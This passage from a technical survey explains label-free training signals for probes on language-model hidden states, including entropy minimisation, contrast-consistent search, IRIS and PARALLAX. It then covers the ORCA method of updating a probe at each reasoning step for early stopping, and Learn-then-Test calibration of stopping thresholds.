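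The share of cases assigned to each class, measured over many inputs, gives some warning of trouble. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on tissue images from one hospital, then updated it by entropy minimisation on images from others, where about half the images were normal. At one hospital, it classified 62.8% of images as normal before the updates and 52.4% afterwards. At another, the share rose from 85.0% to 100%. They argue that the shift had already pushed many tumour images across the decision boundary, and that the updates then moved them further into the wrong group. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) similarly describes entropy minimisation as a form of clustering on the model's own predictions, which goes wrong after a bad start or too many steps.

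These image methods move the features while the decision boundary stays fixed. A probe update moves the boundary instead, but it has the same feedback loop. If most logits are negative, their combined steps lower b, which makes more logits negative. Nielen and colleagues address this by dividing each case's entropy loss by the share of cases predicted to be in its class. This suits classes of equal size, but if a probe correctly flags one prompt in a thousand, the correction would give each flagged prompt about a thousand times the weight of an unflagged one.

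Entropy updates have also worked on a text classifier. In *Addressing Distribution Shift at Test Time in Pre-trained Language Models*, Singh and Ortega (2022) generated 20 reworded copies of each online comment and minimised the entropy of the average prediction across them. This loss penalises both uncertain predictions and disagreement between copies. Singh and Ortega kept each update for later comments, and accuracy at detecting toxic comments rose by 2.9 percentage points from 92.3%. Averaging the predictions without updating the classifier gave a gain of 1.1 points. The method updated the whole classifier and took ten seconds per comment, so it provides little evidence about how much compute a probe update would need or how stable it would be.

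### Agreement with the final answer

A reasoning model eventually produces a target that doesn't depend on the probe, namely its final answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, cut reasoning traces short at different points and made the model answer immediately. They then gave each point the label

c = 1 if the early answer matches the final answer, and 0 otherwise

A second language model judged whether the answers matched. Training then uses the ordinary cross-entropy step, η(c − p)h, and needs no answer key.

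The assumption is that once the answer has stopped changing, further reasoning won't improve it. So c measures whether the answer is stable, not whether it is correct. If a model settles on a wrong answer at the first step and never changes it, every step gets a positive label. That does little harm when the probe only decides when to stop, because the model would have given the same wrong answer anyway. But the signal is unsuitable for deciding whether to trust the answer. Even for stopping, it can mislead if the model reaches a correct answer and later abandons it.

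Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on 500 mathematics and science problems, using the average last-layer hidden state of each reasoning step. On one problem, the model first reached its final answer at step 38 of 48, and the probe's score was 0.717. The score fell to 0.479 while the model rechecked its work, then rose to 0.985 when the model reached the same answer again.

On 50 held-out problems from the same collection, stopping early saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy. On three other benchmarks it saved at most 20%, and at worst it did no better than a fixed limit on length. The probe trained on agreement transferred better than one trained on correctness, both in efficiency and in keeping to the chosen error rate. The correctness probe was overconfident, which Wu and colleagues attribute to test problems that the model can't solve at all. An agreement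 label is still meaningful for such problems because it requires only that the answer stop changing.

They trained the probe beforehand and froze it. Updating it during use would be difficult because the label exists only after the model has finished reasoning. If the probe stops the model early, there is no final answer to compare with, so that trace gives no label. A developer could let a random sample of traces run to the end and use them to update the probe for later inputs, but would not save any computation on that sample. This would not work if the probe were reset for each input.

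### Agreement between a statement and its negation

A clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a training signal from this fact and called the method contrast-consistent search, or CCS. They answered each yes-no question both ways and recorded a hidden state for each version, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No". They then subtracted the average of each group, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The loss for one question is

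(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for the two versions. The first term is zero when the scores add up to one. On its own it would accept 0.5 for both, so the second term pushes the lower score towards zero. The gradient of the first term with respect to W is

2(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)·[p⁺(1 − p⁺)h⁺ + p⁻(1 − p⁻)h⁻]

which vanishes once the scores are consistent. From then on only the second term matters, and like an entropy step it strengthens the existing preference.

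On ten datasets and five language models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

The CCS loss doesn't determine which side means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also outlined a way to choose between the readings without labels, using statements joined by "and". Without such a step, a CCS probe can rank false statements above true ones from the start.

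A more basic objection is that truth is not the only feature with this structure. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention a dog, can achieve the lowest possible loss. If g is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, a probe can output p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. The two scores then always add up to one and the lower one is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

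In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes trained on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic test, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. Simpler methods that look for the direction of greatest variance, or for two clusters, failed in the same way.

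Subtracting each group's average removes the most prominent difference, which is between "Yes" and "No". But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

Recent results for CCS are weak. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output) on 17 datasets, and CCS had an average AUROC of 0.567 on Llama-3.2-3B. All of this work trains the probe beforehand on unlabelled pairs. Updating it during use would require running both versions of each question through the model, and a single question is not enough to estimate the averages that the method subtracts.

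### The language model's stated confidence

A language model can also judge a statement directly and say how sure it is. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, used that confidence as a soft pseudo-label, a number between 0 and 1. Their method, IRIS, asks Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step about whether a statement is correct and to give a probability, c. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this response and trains towards

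t = βc + (1 − β)p

which mixes the stated confidence with the probe's current score. If t counts as a fixed number during the step, the cross-entropy part of the update for a linear probe is ηβ(c − p)h, so the mixing only makes the step smaller. A second loss term, reverse cross-entropy, adds a multiple of

p(1 − p)·log(t / (1 − t))·h

This term shrinks when the probe is already confident, which limits the effect of a wrong label. When t = p, the term equals the entropy step. IRIS uses a small network with three hidden layers, so these formulas describe only its linear counterpart.

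The table gives accuracy on three collections of true and false statements. The labelled probe uses the same hidden states as IRIS, and direct questioning means asking the same model to reason step by step and give a verdict.

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 63.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| Direct questioning | 87.5% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
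| Probe trained with labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

IRIS did better than direct questioning, so a probe trained on imperfect confidence scores can be more accurate than the model's own answers. When Srey and colleagues trained the probe on one topic and tested it on another, accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a 10.5-point loss to a 6.0-point gain. The probe reached 86.3% on True-False with only 32 training statements, all written by the language model.

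The signal works to the extent that the model is more confident about true statements than false ones. It fails on widespread misconceptions and other errors the model is confident about, and averaging over more examples won't remove errors in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that stated confidence poorly predicted whether a model's own answers were true, with an average AUROC of 0.580 on Llama-3.2-3B. They used a different model and task from Srey and colleagues, but their result suggests that the quality of these pseudo-labels varies a good deal.

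Srey and colleagues trained their probe beforehand and did not update it during use. The probe could be updated within a single input, since the confidence is available before the final answer is needed. However, the model would have to write a separate piece of reasoning for every pseudo-label, which takes far more compute than the probe's gradient step.

### Deliberately corrupted answers

Another way to get training pairs without labels is to damage an answer on purpose. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, took a model's response and swapped a name, changed a number, flipped a negation or broke a boundary condition. They trained a small network on the difference between the hidden states of the original and the damaged version, Δh = h − h′. For a linear probe, a natural loss would be

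−log sigmoid(W·Δh)

whose gradient step adds η(1 − sigmoid(W·Δh))Δh to the weights. This raises the score of the original response relative to the damaged copy. The offset b cancels out, so a threshold has to come from somewhere else.

This approach assumes that artificial errors change the hidden states the way real ones do. A model's own mistakes are usually plausible in context, whereas a swapped name may look out of place, so the probe can learn to detect editing rather than errors. The original response may also already be false, in which case the training pair contrasts two false statements, or a false statement with a true one if flipping the negation corrects the mistake.

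On Llama-3.3-70B, the perturbation probe had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57 on five of six datasets. It did best on HaluBench, with 0.68, but probes trained with labels reached about 0.91 there, and a method that compared only the answer texts scored 0.77. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, the perturbation probe scored 0.57, while two leading probes trained with labels scored 0.46 and 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the 0.57 as better than chance, but also report that no method was significantly better than chance on that dataset. Since the probes trained with labels failed there too, the difficulty seems to lie partly in the hidden states or the data, not just in the training signal.

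Most other label-free detectors in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison also scored near chance, but the result depends on the implementation. MIND, a probe trained on automatically generated labels, scored between 0.48 and 0.67 in their tests, while Li and colleagues report an average of 0.755 on Llama-3.2-3B. The original MIND has a model continue a Wikipedia article, then labels the continuation by checking whether the names in it match the real text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version derives labels from the entropy of the output. The two studies also use different models and datasets, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

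Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained the perturbation probe beforehand. Updating a probe with perturbations during use would take less compute than asking for stated confidence, because the language model only has to read the damaged answer, not write anything. The method would still need a complete answer to damage, so it could more easily help a probe that checks finished responses than one that decides when reasoning should stop.

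## Updating a probe at every reasoning step: the ORCA method

Reasoning models often keep writing long after they could have given the right answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut correct traces short after each step and forced the model to answer from the steps so far. On the competition problems of MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 did not need the last 69% of its steps on average. In half of the traces it needed at most two steps, although the average trace had 21. This may overstate how many steps were unnecessary, because a model forced to answer early can finish the calculation inside its answer. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer from the same shortened traces, the last 58% of the steps were unnecessary on average.

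A probe that detects when the answer has become correct could be used to stop the trace there. Stopping too early can leave a wrong answer where further reasoning would have reached the right one, whereas stopping too late only wastes computation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained small fixed probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct from the hidden state at its end. Stopping once the score was high enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without loss of accuracy. But the probes transferred unevenly. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.82 on similar problems, 0.69 on a harder mathematics competition and 0.56 on logic questions.

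### Thought Calibration, the fixed predecessor

Wu and three colleagues built Thought Calibration around fixed probes, and all four later co-wrote the ORCA paper. Thought Calibration counts a section between blank lines as a step if it contains "wait" or "but", words that often introduce a check or a change of plan. It averages the hidden states over each step because those of single tokens vary a lot. Principal component analysis then reduces this average to its coordinates along the 256 directions in which the data vary most. A linear probe turns these coordinates into a score, and the method averages the scores over ten steps before comparing the result with a threshold.

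Besides the probes for correctness and for agreement with the final answer, Wu and colleagues tried a score based on novelty. They pictured reasoning as a tree, in which a step either adds a new leaf or goes back over old ground, and trained one probe to detect attempts at an answer and another to detect new information. The stopping score was

P(attempt) × (1 − P(new))

so it was highest when the model repeated an answer without adding anything.

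Novelty was hard to detect from a single step. On held-out problems, linear probes for novelty had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.69 across three models, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for correctness and agreement. A small neural network given only the current step did little better, but a small Transformer that was also given the earlier steps reached 0.77 to 0.79. Access to earlier steps may not explain the whole gain, because the Transformer's input was the full hidden states instead of 256 numbers. Still, whether a step is new depends on the steps before it, and a fixed linear probe can use only the information about them that the language model has carried into the current hidden state. ORCA updates the probe at every step, so the probe's weights can also store information about earlier steps.

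### ORCA's inner loop

Zhou and colleagues kept the way of cutting and averaging steps but dropped the reduction to 256 numbers. For each problem, the plain version of ORCA works as follows:

1. Set the probe's weights to their starting values, W₀ and b₀.
2. When the language model completes a step, average its hidden states into h and compute s = sigmoid(W·h + b).
3. If s has reached the threshold τ, stop the reasoning and return the current answer.
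4. Otherwise, take one gradient step on the loss (s − 0)², which changes W and b, and wait for the next step.

If no score reaches the threshold, the model reasons until it uses up its budget, and its final answer is kept. Zhou and colleagues choose the threshold beforehand by running the whole procedure, including the updates, on held-out problems, then keep it fixed throughout.

ORCA scores each step before updating the probe on it, so an update can affect only later steps and no step can lower its own score. ORCA takes its update rule from the language-model layers of Sun and colleagues, but those layers update on a token first and then compute that token's output with the new weights.

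The paper does not make clear whether ORCA smooths the scores before comparing them with the threshold. Its experimental section mentions smoothing them over ten steps, as in Thought Calibration, but its algorithm uses the unsmoothed score.

### Why the target is always zero

The natural target would be 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, but nobody knows which during use, so ORCA always trains the probe towards 0. Zhou and colleagues use the zeros to adapt the probe to what reasoning on this particular problem looks like before the answer is found. They don't claim that the answer must be wrong whenever the probe has not stopped the reasoning. Zeros would often be false as labels, because a trace that runs past its first correct step keeps receiving them.

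The ORCA paper describes the probe as then working as a "novelty detector". Each update lowers the score of hidden states that resemble earlier ones. When the model makes a breakthrough, the hidden state changes, the earlier updates no longer fit it, and the score rises. In Thought Calibration, by contrast, the novelty score was high when a step added nothing new.

A constant target also avoids the feedback loop of self-training and entropy minimisation. If a wrong step had a score of 0.7, ORCA would lower the score, while those methods would raise it towards 1 and bring the trace closer to stopping too early.

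Zhou and colleagues give another reason. Every step before the first correct one has a true label of zero, so the updates up to that point are the same in training as in use.

### Training the starting weights

The outer loop uses labelled traces to find starting weights that give good scores after a series of updates towards zero. For each training problem, it runs the inner loop along the entire trace, records the scores and computes

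L = Σ (s_t − C_t)²

where C_t is the true label of step t, from either correctness or agreement with the final answer. It then changes W₀ and b₀ to reduce L. Zhou and colleagues trained on 3,000 mathematics problems, with traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and, in their main experiments, hidden states from Qwen2.5-32B. The outer loop went through the data 20 times for the plain probe, while the inner step size η stayed at 0.01.

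A change in W₀ affects the score at step t directly. It also changes every earlier score, and those scores determine the size of the updates made before step t. The outer loop has to account for both effects when it differentiates through the inner updates. To reduce computation, Zhou and colleagues truncate this calculation by tracing the effects back through only a limited number of updates.

The paper doesn't make clear which label the inner loop uses in training after the first correct step. The inner loss uses a label C_t, which the paper defines for training as correctness or agreement, and the list of symbols fixes C_t at zero only for use after training. On that reading, the inner loop trains towards 1 once the answer is correct. But an appendix states that supervision enters only through the outer objective, which suggests that the label is zero at every step. The training algorithm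 doesn't specify the label.

Both readings give the same score at the first correct step, because every earlier update used a zero. The scores differ after that, because an update towards 1 adds 2η·s(1 − s)²·h to W and raises the scores of similar steps, while an update towards 0 lowers them. If training used ones, the outer loop could come to depend on this increase, which is absent during use, and later scores could then be too low. This would matter most when the probe continues past the first correct step, which would be common with smoothing over ten steps.

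### How an update changes later scores

For the plain probe, the effect of the updates can be written out exactly. With a target of zero, one squared-error update changes W by

−2η·s²(1 − s)·h

and changes b by the same expression without h. Adding up all the updates before step t gives the logit

z_t = W₀·h_t + b₀ − 2η Σ s_i²(1 − s_i)(h_i·h_t + 1)

where the sum runs over the earlier steps i. The first two terms are the starting probe's logit. The rest is a penalty that grows with the dot product between the current hidden state and each earlier one.

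This is a case of a general result. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows that the output of any linear layer trained by gradient descent equals the output of its starting weights plus a sum over its past training inputs, each weighted by its dot product with the current input. The identity goes back to the 1960s. The paper also points out that every past input stays in the sum. In ORCA, this means the update from step 1 counts as much at step 200 as at step 2.

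How much a step adds to the penalty depends on its score s through the factor s²(1 − s), which is 0.009 at s = 0.1, peaks at 0.148 at s = 2/3 and falls to zero as s approaches 1. Steps that the probe rates as far from finished therefore add almost nothing, and the largest additions come from steps with middling to high scores, which come closest to causing a premature stop.

Suppose that η = 0.01, the current score is 0.6 and the hidden state has a squared norm of 100. The update's weight is 2 × 0.01 × 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.00288. If the next step has exactly the same hidden state, its logit falls from 0.405 to

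0.405 − 0.00288 × (100 + 1) = 0.115

and its score falls from 0.60 to 0.53. If the next hidden state is orthogonal to the current one, the dot product is zero and only the change in b remains. A starting score of 0.600 then becomes 0.599.

The table extends the example to longer traces. Every step would score 0.60 with the starting weights, and every pair of steps has the same cosine similarity.

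| Cosine between steps | Score at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 6 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact repetition) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

After ten repetitions of the same hidden state, an eleventh would score 0.22, but an orthogonal hidden state would still score 0.60, so the probe acts as a novelty detector.

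*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes how real hidden states from one layer share a common direction, so even two random ones often have a cosine above 0.5. Averaging over many tokens raises the cosine further, because differences between individual tokens partly cancel. The middle row of the table is therefore more realistic than the bottom one. Scores fall as a trace gets longer even if no step repeats another, and a breakthrough has to stand out against that decline.

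The squared norm of 100 is also illustrative. Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, measured the hidden states of final tokens in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the 24th layer of two of them, the median norms were 19 and 28. With a norm of 28, one update in the example would lower the score of a repeated state from 0.60 to about 0.13. At the last layer of the third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the median norm was 547. With that norm, one update would lower the score of a repeated state to almost zero, and would lower the logit by more than 8 even for a state whose cosine similarity to the first was only 0.01.

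Zhou and colleagues average over tokens, use larger models and do not report norms, so we can't apply these figures directly to their work. In a trace they plot, the score starts near 0.65 and later passes 0.83, which would be surprising if each update were that drastic. The outer loop can also partly compensate for large norms by choosing starting weights that keep early scores close to zero, where the updates are small.

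### The variant with learned projections

The plain probe uses the same vector h for updating and for scoring. A larger variant first passes h through two learned matrices, θ_K for updates and θ_Q for scores, each of which reduces it from 5,120 numbers to 128. The score is

s_t = sigmoid(W·(θ_Q h_t) + b)

and the inner loss is the square of a separate score, u_t = sigmoid(W·(θ_K h_t) + b). The outer loop learns both matrices and then freezes them, so only W and b change during use. This raises the number of trained weights from 5,121 to about 1.3 million.

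Sun and colleagues used the same pair of projections in their layers. θ_K determines what the updates store about a step, and θ_Q determines what the score compares with the stored information. In the logit formula, the starting term becomes W₀·(θ_Q h_t) + b₀, the similarity between steps becomes (θ_K h_i)·(θ_Q h_t), and the weight of each earlier step depends on u_i instead of s_i.

Judging by the formula, learned similarity could help in two ways. First, the projections can discard the direction that all hidden states share, so that an unremarkable new step does not count as a repetition. Second, they can make the similarity between certain pairs of steps fall below −1. The update from the earlier step then raises the later score instead of lowering it, so the probe could learn that one kind of step makes another more promising. The plain probe can do this only when the raw dot product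 of two hidden states is below −1, which the shared direction makes unlikely.

The drawback is having to learn many more weights from 3,000 problems. Zhou and colleagues recommend the plain probe as the default. They also tried versions with layer normalisation, a residual connection, one shared projection, a learned step size and a two-layer network.

### Detecting a departure instead of a correct answer

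Several consequences follow from the formula for the plain probe. They are deductions and not findings from the ORCA experiments.

An update can only lower later scores, unless two hidden states have a dot product below −1. The score therefore never exceeds what the starting weights alone would give, and its rise at a breakthrough is relative to the steps just before it. With the same starting weights and threshold, updating can delay a stop but never bring it forward. If ORCA stops earlier than a fixed probe, it must have better starting weights or a lower threshold. The updates can make a lower threshold safe by holding down scores that would otherwise eventually cross it during long runs of wrong steps.

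This helps most on a problem where the starting probe scores everything too high, because ORCA in effect corrects a constant offset separately for each problem. Suppose wrong steps on an unfamiliar type of problem score between 0.6 and 0.7, with some random variation, and the threshold is 0.75. With a fixed probe, each wrong step is another chance for random variation to push the score over the threshold and stop the reasoning by mistake. ORCA's scores would soon drop well below the threshold, and only a step unlike the others, or one with a much higher starting score, could reach it.

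The updates contain no information about whether an answer is right. A correct solution differs from the earlier steps, but so does a mistaken new approach, a digression or a switch from algebra to computer code. The penalty is small for all of these, so the starting weights determine which of them score high enough to stop the trace. A model may also reach the right answer at the end of a long, uniform calculation, where the hidden state may look much like the earlier ones and the penalty would apply in full.

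The starting weights therefore still have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar problems. If they rank wrong answers above right ones, the updates can't detect the error, as in the earlier example with four hidden states and two sets of labels.

Repetition is a different difficulty, because models repeat themselves most after they have found an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote between one candidate answer and the next. The answer stayed the same in over 90% of cases, and changes from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2%. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise reports that checking after an answer mostly repeats earlier reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, such checks corrected only five failed answers, each time by fixing the formatting.

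If ORCA misses the first correct step, each update makes the next one harder to recognise, because the following steps are likely to resemble the first. Smoothing would make this worse. A single jump from 0.3 to 0.9 raises a ten-step average by only 0.06, so scores would have to stay high for several steps while the updates pull them down. In the Thought Calibration trace described earlier, the fixed probe's score was higher when the model returned to its answer than when it first reached it. ORCA would subtract a penalty from that later score, although a high enough starting score could outweigh it.

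If a model keeps repeating the same reasoning on a problem it can't solve, its scores would also fall, so ORCA would tend to let it run to the end of its budget. Wu and colleagues found that Thought Calibration tended to cut off long, unsuccessful traces first. Neither choice affects accuracy much if the model would have failed anyway, but letting the trace continue uses more computation.

In half of Zhai and colleagues' MATH-500 traces, DeepSeek-R1 can answer correctly after one or two steps. ORCA has made at most one update by then, so up to that point it is almost the same as a fixed probe with weights W₀. ORCA has time for more updates on harder problems, where Kang and colleagues found that the first candidate answer appears later in the trace.

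## Error guarantees for a probe that changes during use

Zhou and colleagues base ORCA's error guarantee on how they choose the threshold, because a probe score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of stops at that score are right, and ORCA's scores also depend on how many times the probe has been updated. They use Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method from Angelopoulos and colleagues that needs held-out calibration problems but works even if the scores are inaccurate.

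### How Learn-then-Test chooses a threshold

The user sets two numbers. The risk target δ is the highest acceptable error rate, for example stopping too early on 10% of problems. The failure level ε is the acceptable chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds this target, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 5%. The procedure then has five steps:

1. List candidate thresholds from the most cautious (the highest) to the most aggressive, before looking at any calibration results.
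2. Run the stopping procedure with the first candidate on n calibration problems and count the errors, k.
3. Compute the p-value, P(Binomial(n, δ) ≤ k), which is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly δ.
4. If the p-value is at most ε, the candidate passes and the next one gets its turn. Testing ends at the first failure.
5. Use the last candidate that passed. If none did, let the model reason to the end.

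Suppose there are 50 calibration problems, the target is 10%, and a threshold produces one error. Its p-value is the chance of no errors plus the chance of exactly one:

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ = 0.005 + 0.029 = 0.034

This is below 0.05, so the threshold passes. The table shows a full run with invented error counts.

| Threshold | Errors in 50 problems | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.005 | Passes |
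| 0.90 | 1 | 0.034 | Passes and is chosen |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0.112 | Fails, so testing ends |
| 0.80 | 4 | – | Not tested |

The chosen threshold has an observed error rate of 2%, far below the 10% target, because 50 problems provide little evidence. With 1,000 problems, the size of ORCA's calibration set, a threshold could pass with about 84 errors. At a 5% target, no threshold can pass with fewer than 59 problems, because even one with no errors has a p-value of 0.051 on 58 problems and 0.0485 on 59.

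Because the procedure tests thresholds in order, trying many of them does not increase the error bound. It can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most ε.

The method of testing thresholds and the calculation of p-values greatly affect how much computation a stopping rule saves. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, applied Learn-then-Test to a learned stopping rule with a 5% target and calibration sets of 99 to 660 questions. The rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average. It saved 13.8% when they replaced ordered testing with a correction for the number of thresholds, and 0.9% when they replaced the binomial calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound. For zero errors in 59 problems, the binomial calculation gives a p-value of 0.0485, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.74.

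### Why updates within one input preserve the guarantee

Zhou and colleagues calibrate the whole ORCA procedure, including updates and resets, instead of the probe. This avoids having to calibrate the updated probe itself, which seems harder than calibrating a fixed one because its weights at step 50 depend on the previous 49 steps. They treat the procedure as a single function that takes a problem and some random numbers and returns an answer. Learn-then-Test only requires checking whether each answer counts as an error.

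The probe's weights return to W₀ before every problem, so the same function is applied to each one. If the problems are drawn independently from one distribution, the errors are also independent and identically distributed, and the binomial calculation is as valid as it would be for a fixed probe. The guarantee also covers the change in hidden states from early to late reasoning, because the calibration traces include that change.

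This argument fails if updates carry over from one problem to the next. By problem 1,001, the probe would have been updated on 1,000 earlier problems, and its errors could follow a different distribution from those counted in calibration. A developer could instead treat each whole stream of problems as one calibration case, but would need dozens of separate streams.

Calibrating ORCA need not require more runs than calibrating a fixed probe. The updates before a stop do not depend on the threshold, so one complete run per problem is enough to determine where each candidate threshold would have stopped it.

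The proof requires that the starting weights were trained without any of the calibration problems, and that the policy is the same in calibration and in use. The guarantee no longer applies if a developer calibrates with a frozen probe and then turns on the updates, or changes the prompts, sampling settings or language model after calibration. Zhou and colleagues recommend recalibrating after such a change, or reweighting the calibration cases to correct for it.

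Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over prompts. If 90% of prompts are easy, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are hard, with an 82% error rate, the average is 10%. A procedure can therefore meet a 10% target and still fail on most hard prompts. There is also up to a 5% chance that an unrepresentative calibration set produces a threshold whose average error rate exceeds the target.

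The theorem behind ORCA's guarantee assumes that calibration problems and later problems come from the same distribution, so the guarantee does not extend to a different distribution of prompts. Zhou and colleagues present ORCA as giving valid confidence estimates under distribution shift, but the evidence for this is experimental. On one new benchmark, ORCA's error rate reached 30% with a target of 10%.

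### Calibrated stopping on a new task

Dong and colleagues tested calibrated stopping rules on tasks other than the ones they were calibrated on. They compared two kinds of rule on 15 combinations of four open reasoning models and five benchmarks. The first kind set the same token limit for every question. The second paused the reasoning at up to 14 points, asked for a provisional answer each time, and used a logistic regression to decide whether to stop. The regression had eight features, such as the model's confidence and how long the answer had stayed the same. Neither rule changes during use, so the results are only indirect evidence about updated probes.

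They count a question as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but the early answer is wrong. They aimed to lose at most 5% of all questions. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly with full reasoning can therefore lose one in twelve of those correct answers. Zhou and colleagues leave out problems that the model never solves from their evaluation, so the same percentage is a stricter limit there.

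On the tasks used for calibration, the token limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%, but results differed greatly between tasks. With Qwen3 models, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the token limit on free-form mathematics, where some answers settle much later than others. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the token limit saved 4 to 14 points more.

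They also tried a fixed linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. It saved 14.1% of tokens on MATH-500, where the token limit saved 13.7%, and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, where the token limit saved 31.1%. The probe's AUROC was only about 0.7, so a better probe might save more. Still, a probe that saves tokens relative to full reasoning may be no better than a token limit. Zhou and colleagues compare ORCA with fixed and untrained probes, but not with a token limit.

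To test transfer, Dong and colleagues calibrated each rule on one task and applied it unchanged to another task, using the same model. This gave 44 ordered pairs of tasks.

| | Token limit | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs above the 5% target, out of 44 | 18 | 18 |
| Moves from shorter to longer traces above the target, out of 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Moves from longer to shorter traces above the target, out of 22 | 1 | 2 |
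| Highest loss on a new task | 50.8% | 45.0% |
| Highest loss after recalibration | 3.4% | 3.6% |

Most failures came from moving to a task that needs longer reasoning. A limit that suits short arithmetic problems cuts off competition problems before the model has solved them. Moving to a task that needs shorter reasoning was usually safe but wasteful. In that direction, the token limit saved 6.7% of tokens on average, while a limit calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

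The learned rule exceeded the target in as many pairs as the token limit did, even though it responds to each question individually. Responding to the input is therefore not enough to make a calibrated threshold transfer. ORCA might behave differently on longer traces, because the penalty on its scores tends to grow with every step, which makes it more cautious. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

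To recalibrate, Dong and colleagues kept the trained classifier and chose a new threshold on questions from the new task. This brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairs. No threshold passed with 25 or 50 questions, because at least 59 are needed. With 200 questions, the recalibrated learned rule saved 17.9% of tokens, compared with 21.3% when they used half of the new task's questions for calibration.

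Retraining the classifier on the new task, as well as changing the threshold, saved more tokens than changing the threshold alone. For Qwen3 models, retraining raised the savings from 23.1% to 28.2%. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it raised them from 8.2% to 14.3%, but the token limit saved more, at 19.4%.

For early stopping, a probe can be recalibrated without new labels by measuring how often the early answer differs from the answer after full reasoning. A question is lost when full reasoning gives the right answer and the early answer is wrong. The two answers differ on every lost question, so the share of questions where they differ is at least as large as the share lost. A threshold that keeps disagreement below 5% therefore also keeps losses below 5%. The threshold will be stricter than necessary, because disagreement also includes cases where both answers are wrong but different,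 or where only the early one is right.

The developer still has to let some traces run to the end, as with training on agreement labels. Dong and colleagues recommend running both the stopping rule and full reasoning on a sample of traffic, and recalibrating when the measured loss exceeds the target.

### Stopping without calibration data

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses a validation set to choose two thresholds. The upper one stops the reasoning when the model is confident in its answer, and the lower one ends the attempt when confidence is not growing fast enough. Like ORCA's threshold, both can lose their guarantee on new data.

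Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, try to avoid the validation set. Their method compares a signal with its recent values instead of with a fixed threshold. The signal that worked best was answer stability. After each chunk of reasoning, they force the model to give an answer and count how many chunks in a row have produced the same one. They cap the count at eight, divide by eight and smooth the result to get a signal s_t between 0 and 1.

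The method keeps a slow running average of the signal,

e_t = 0.05·s_t + 0.95·e_{t−1}

and takes the difference φ_t = s_t − e_t as evidence for stopping. It combines the evidence by multiplication:

E_t = (1 + λ₁φ₁)(1 + λ₂φ₂) … (1 + λ_tφ_t)

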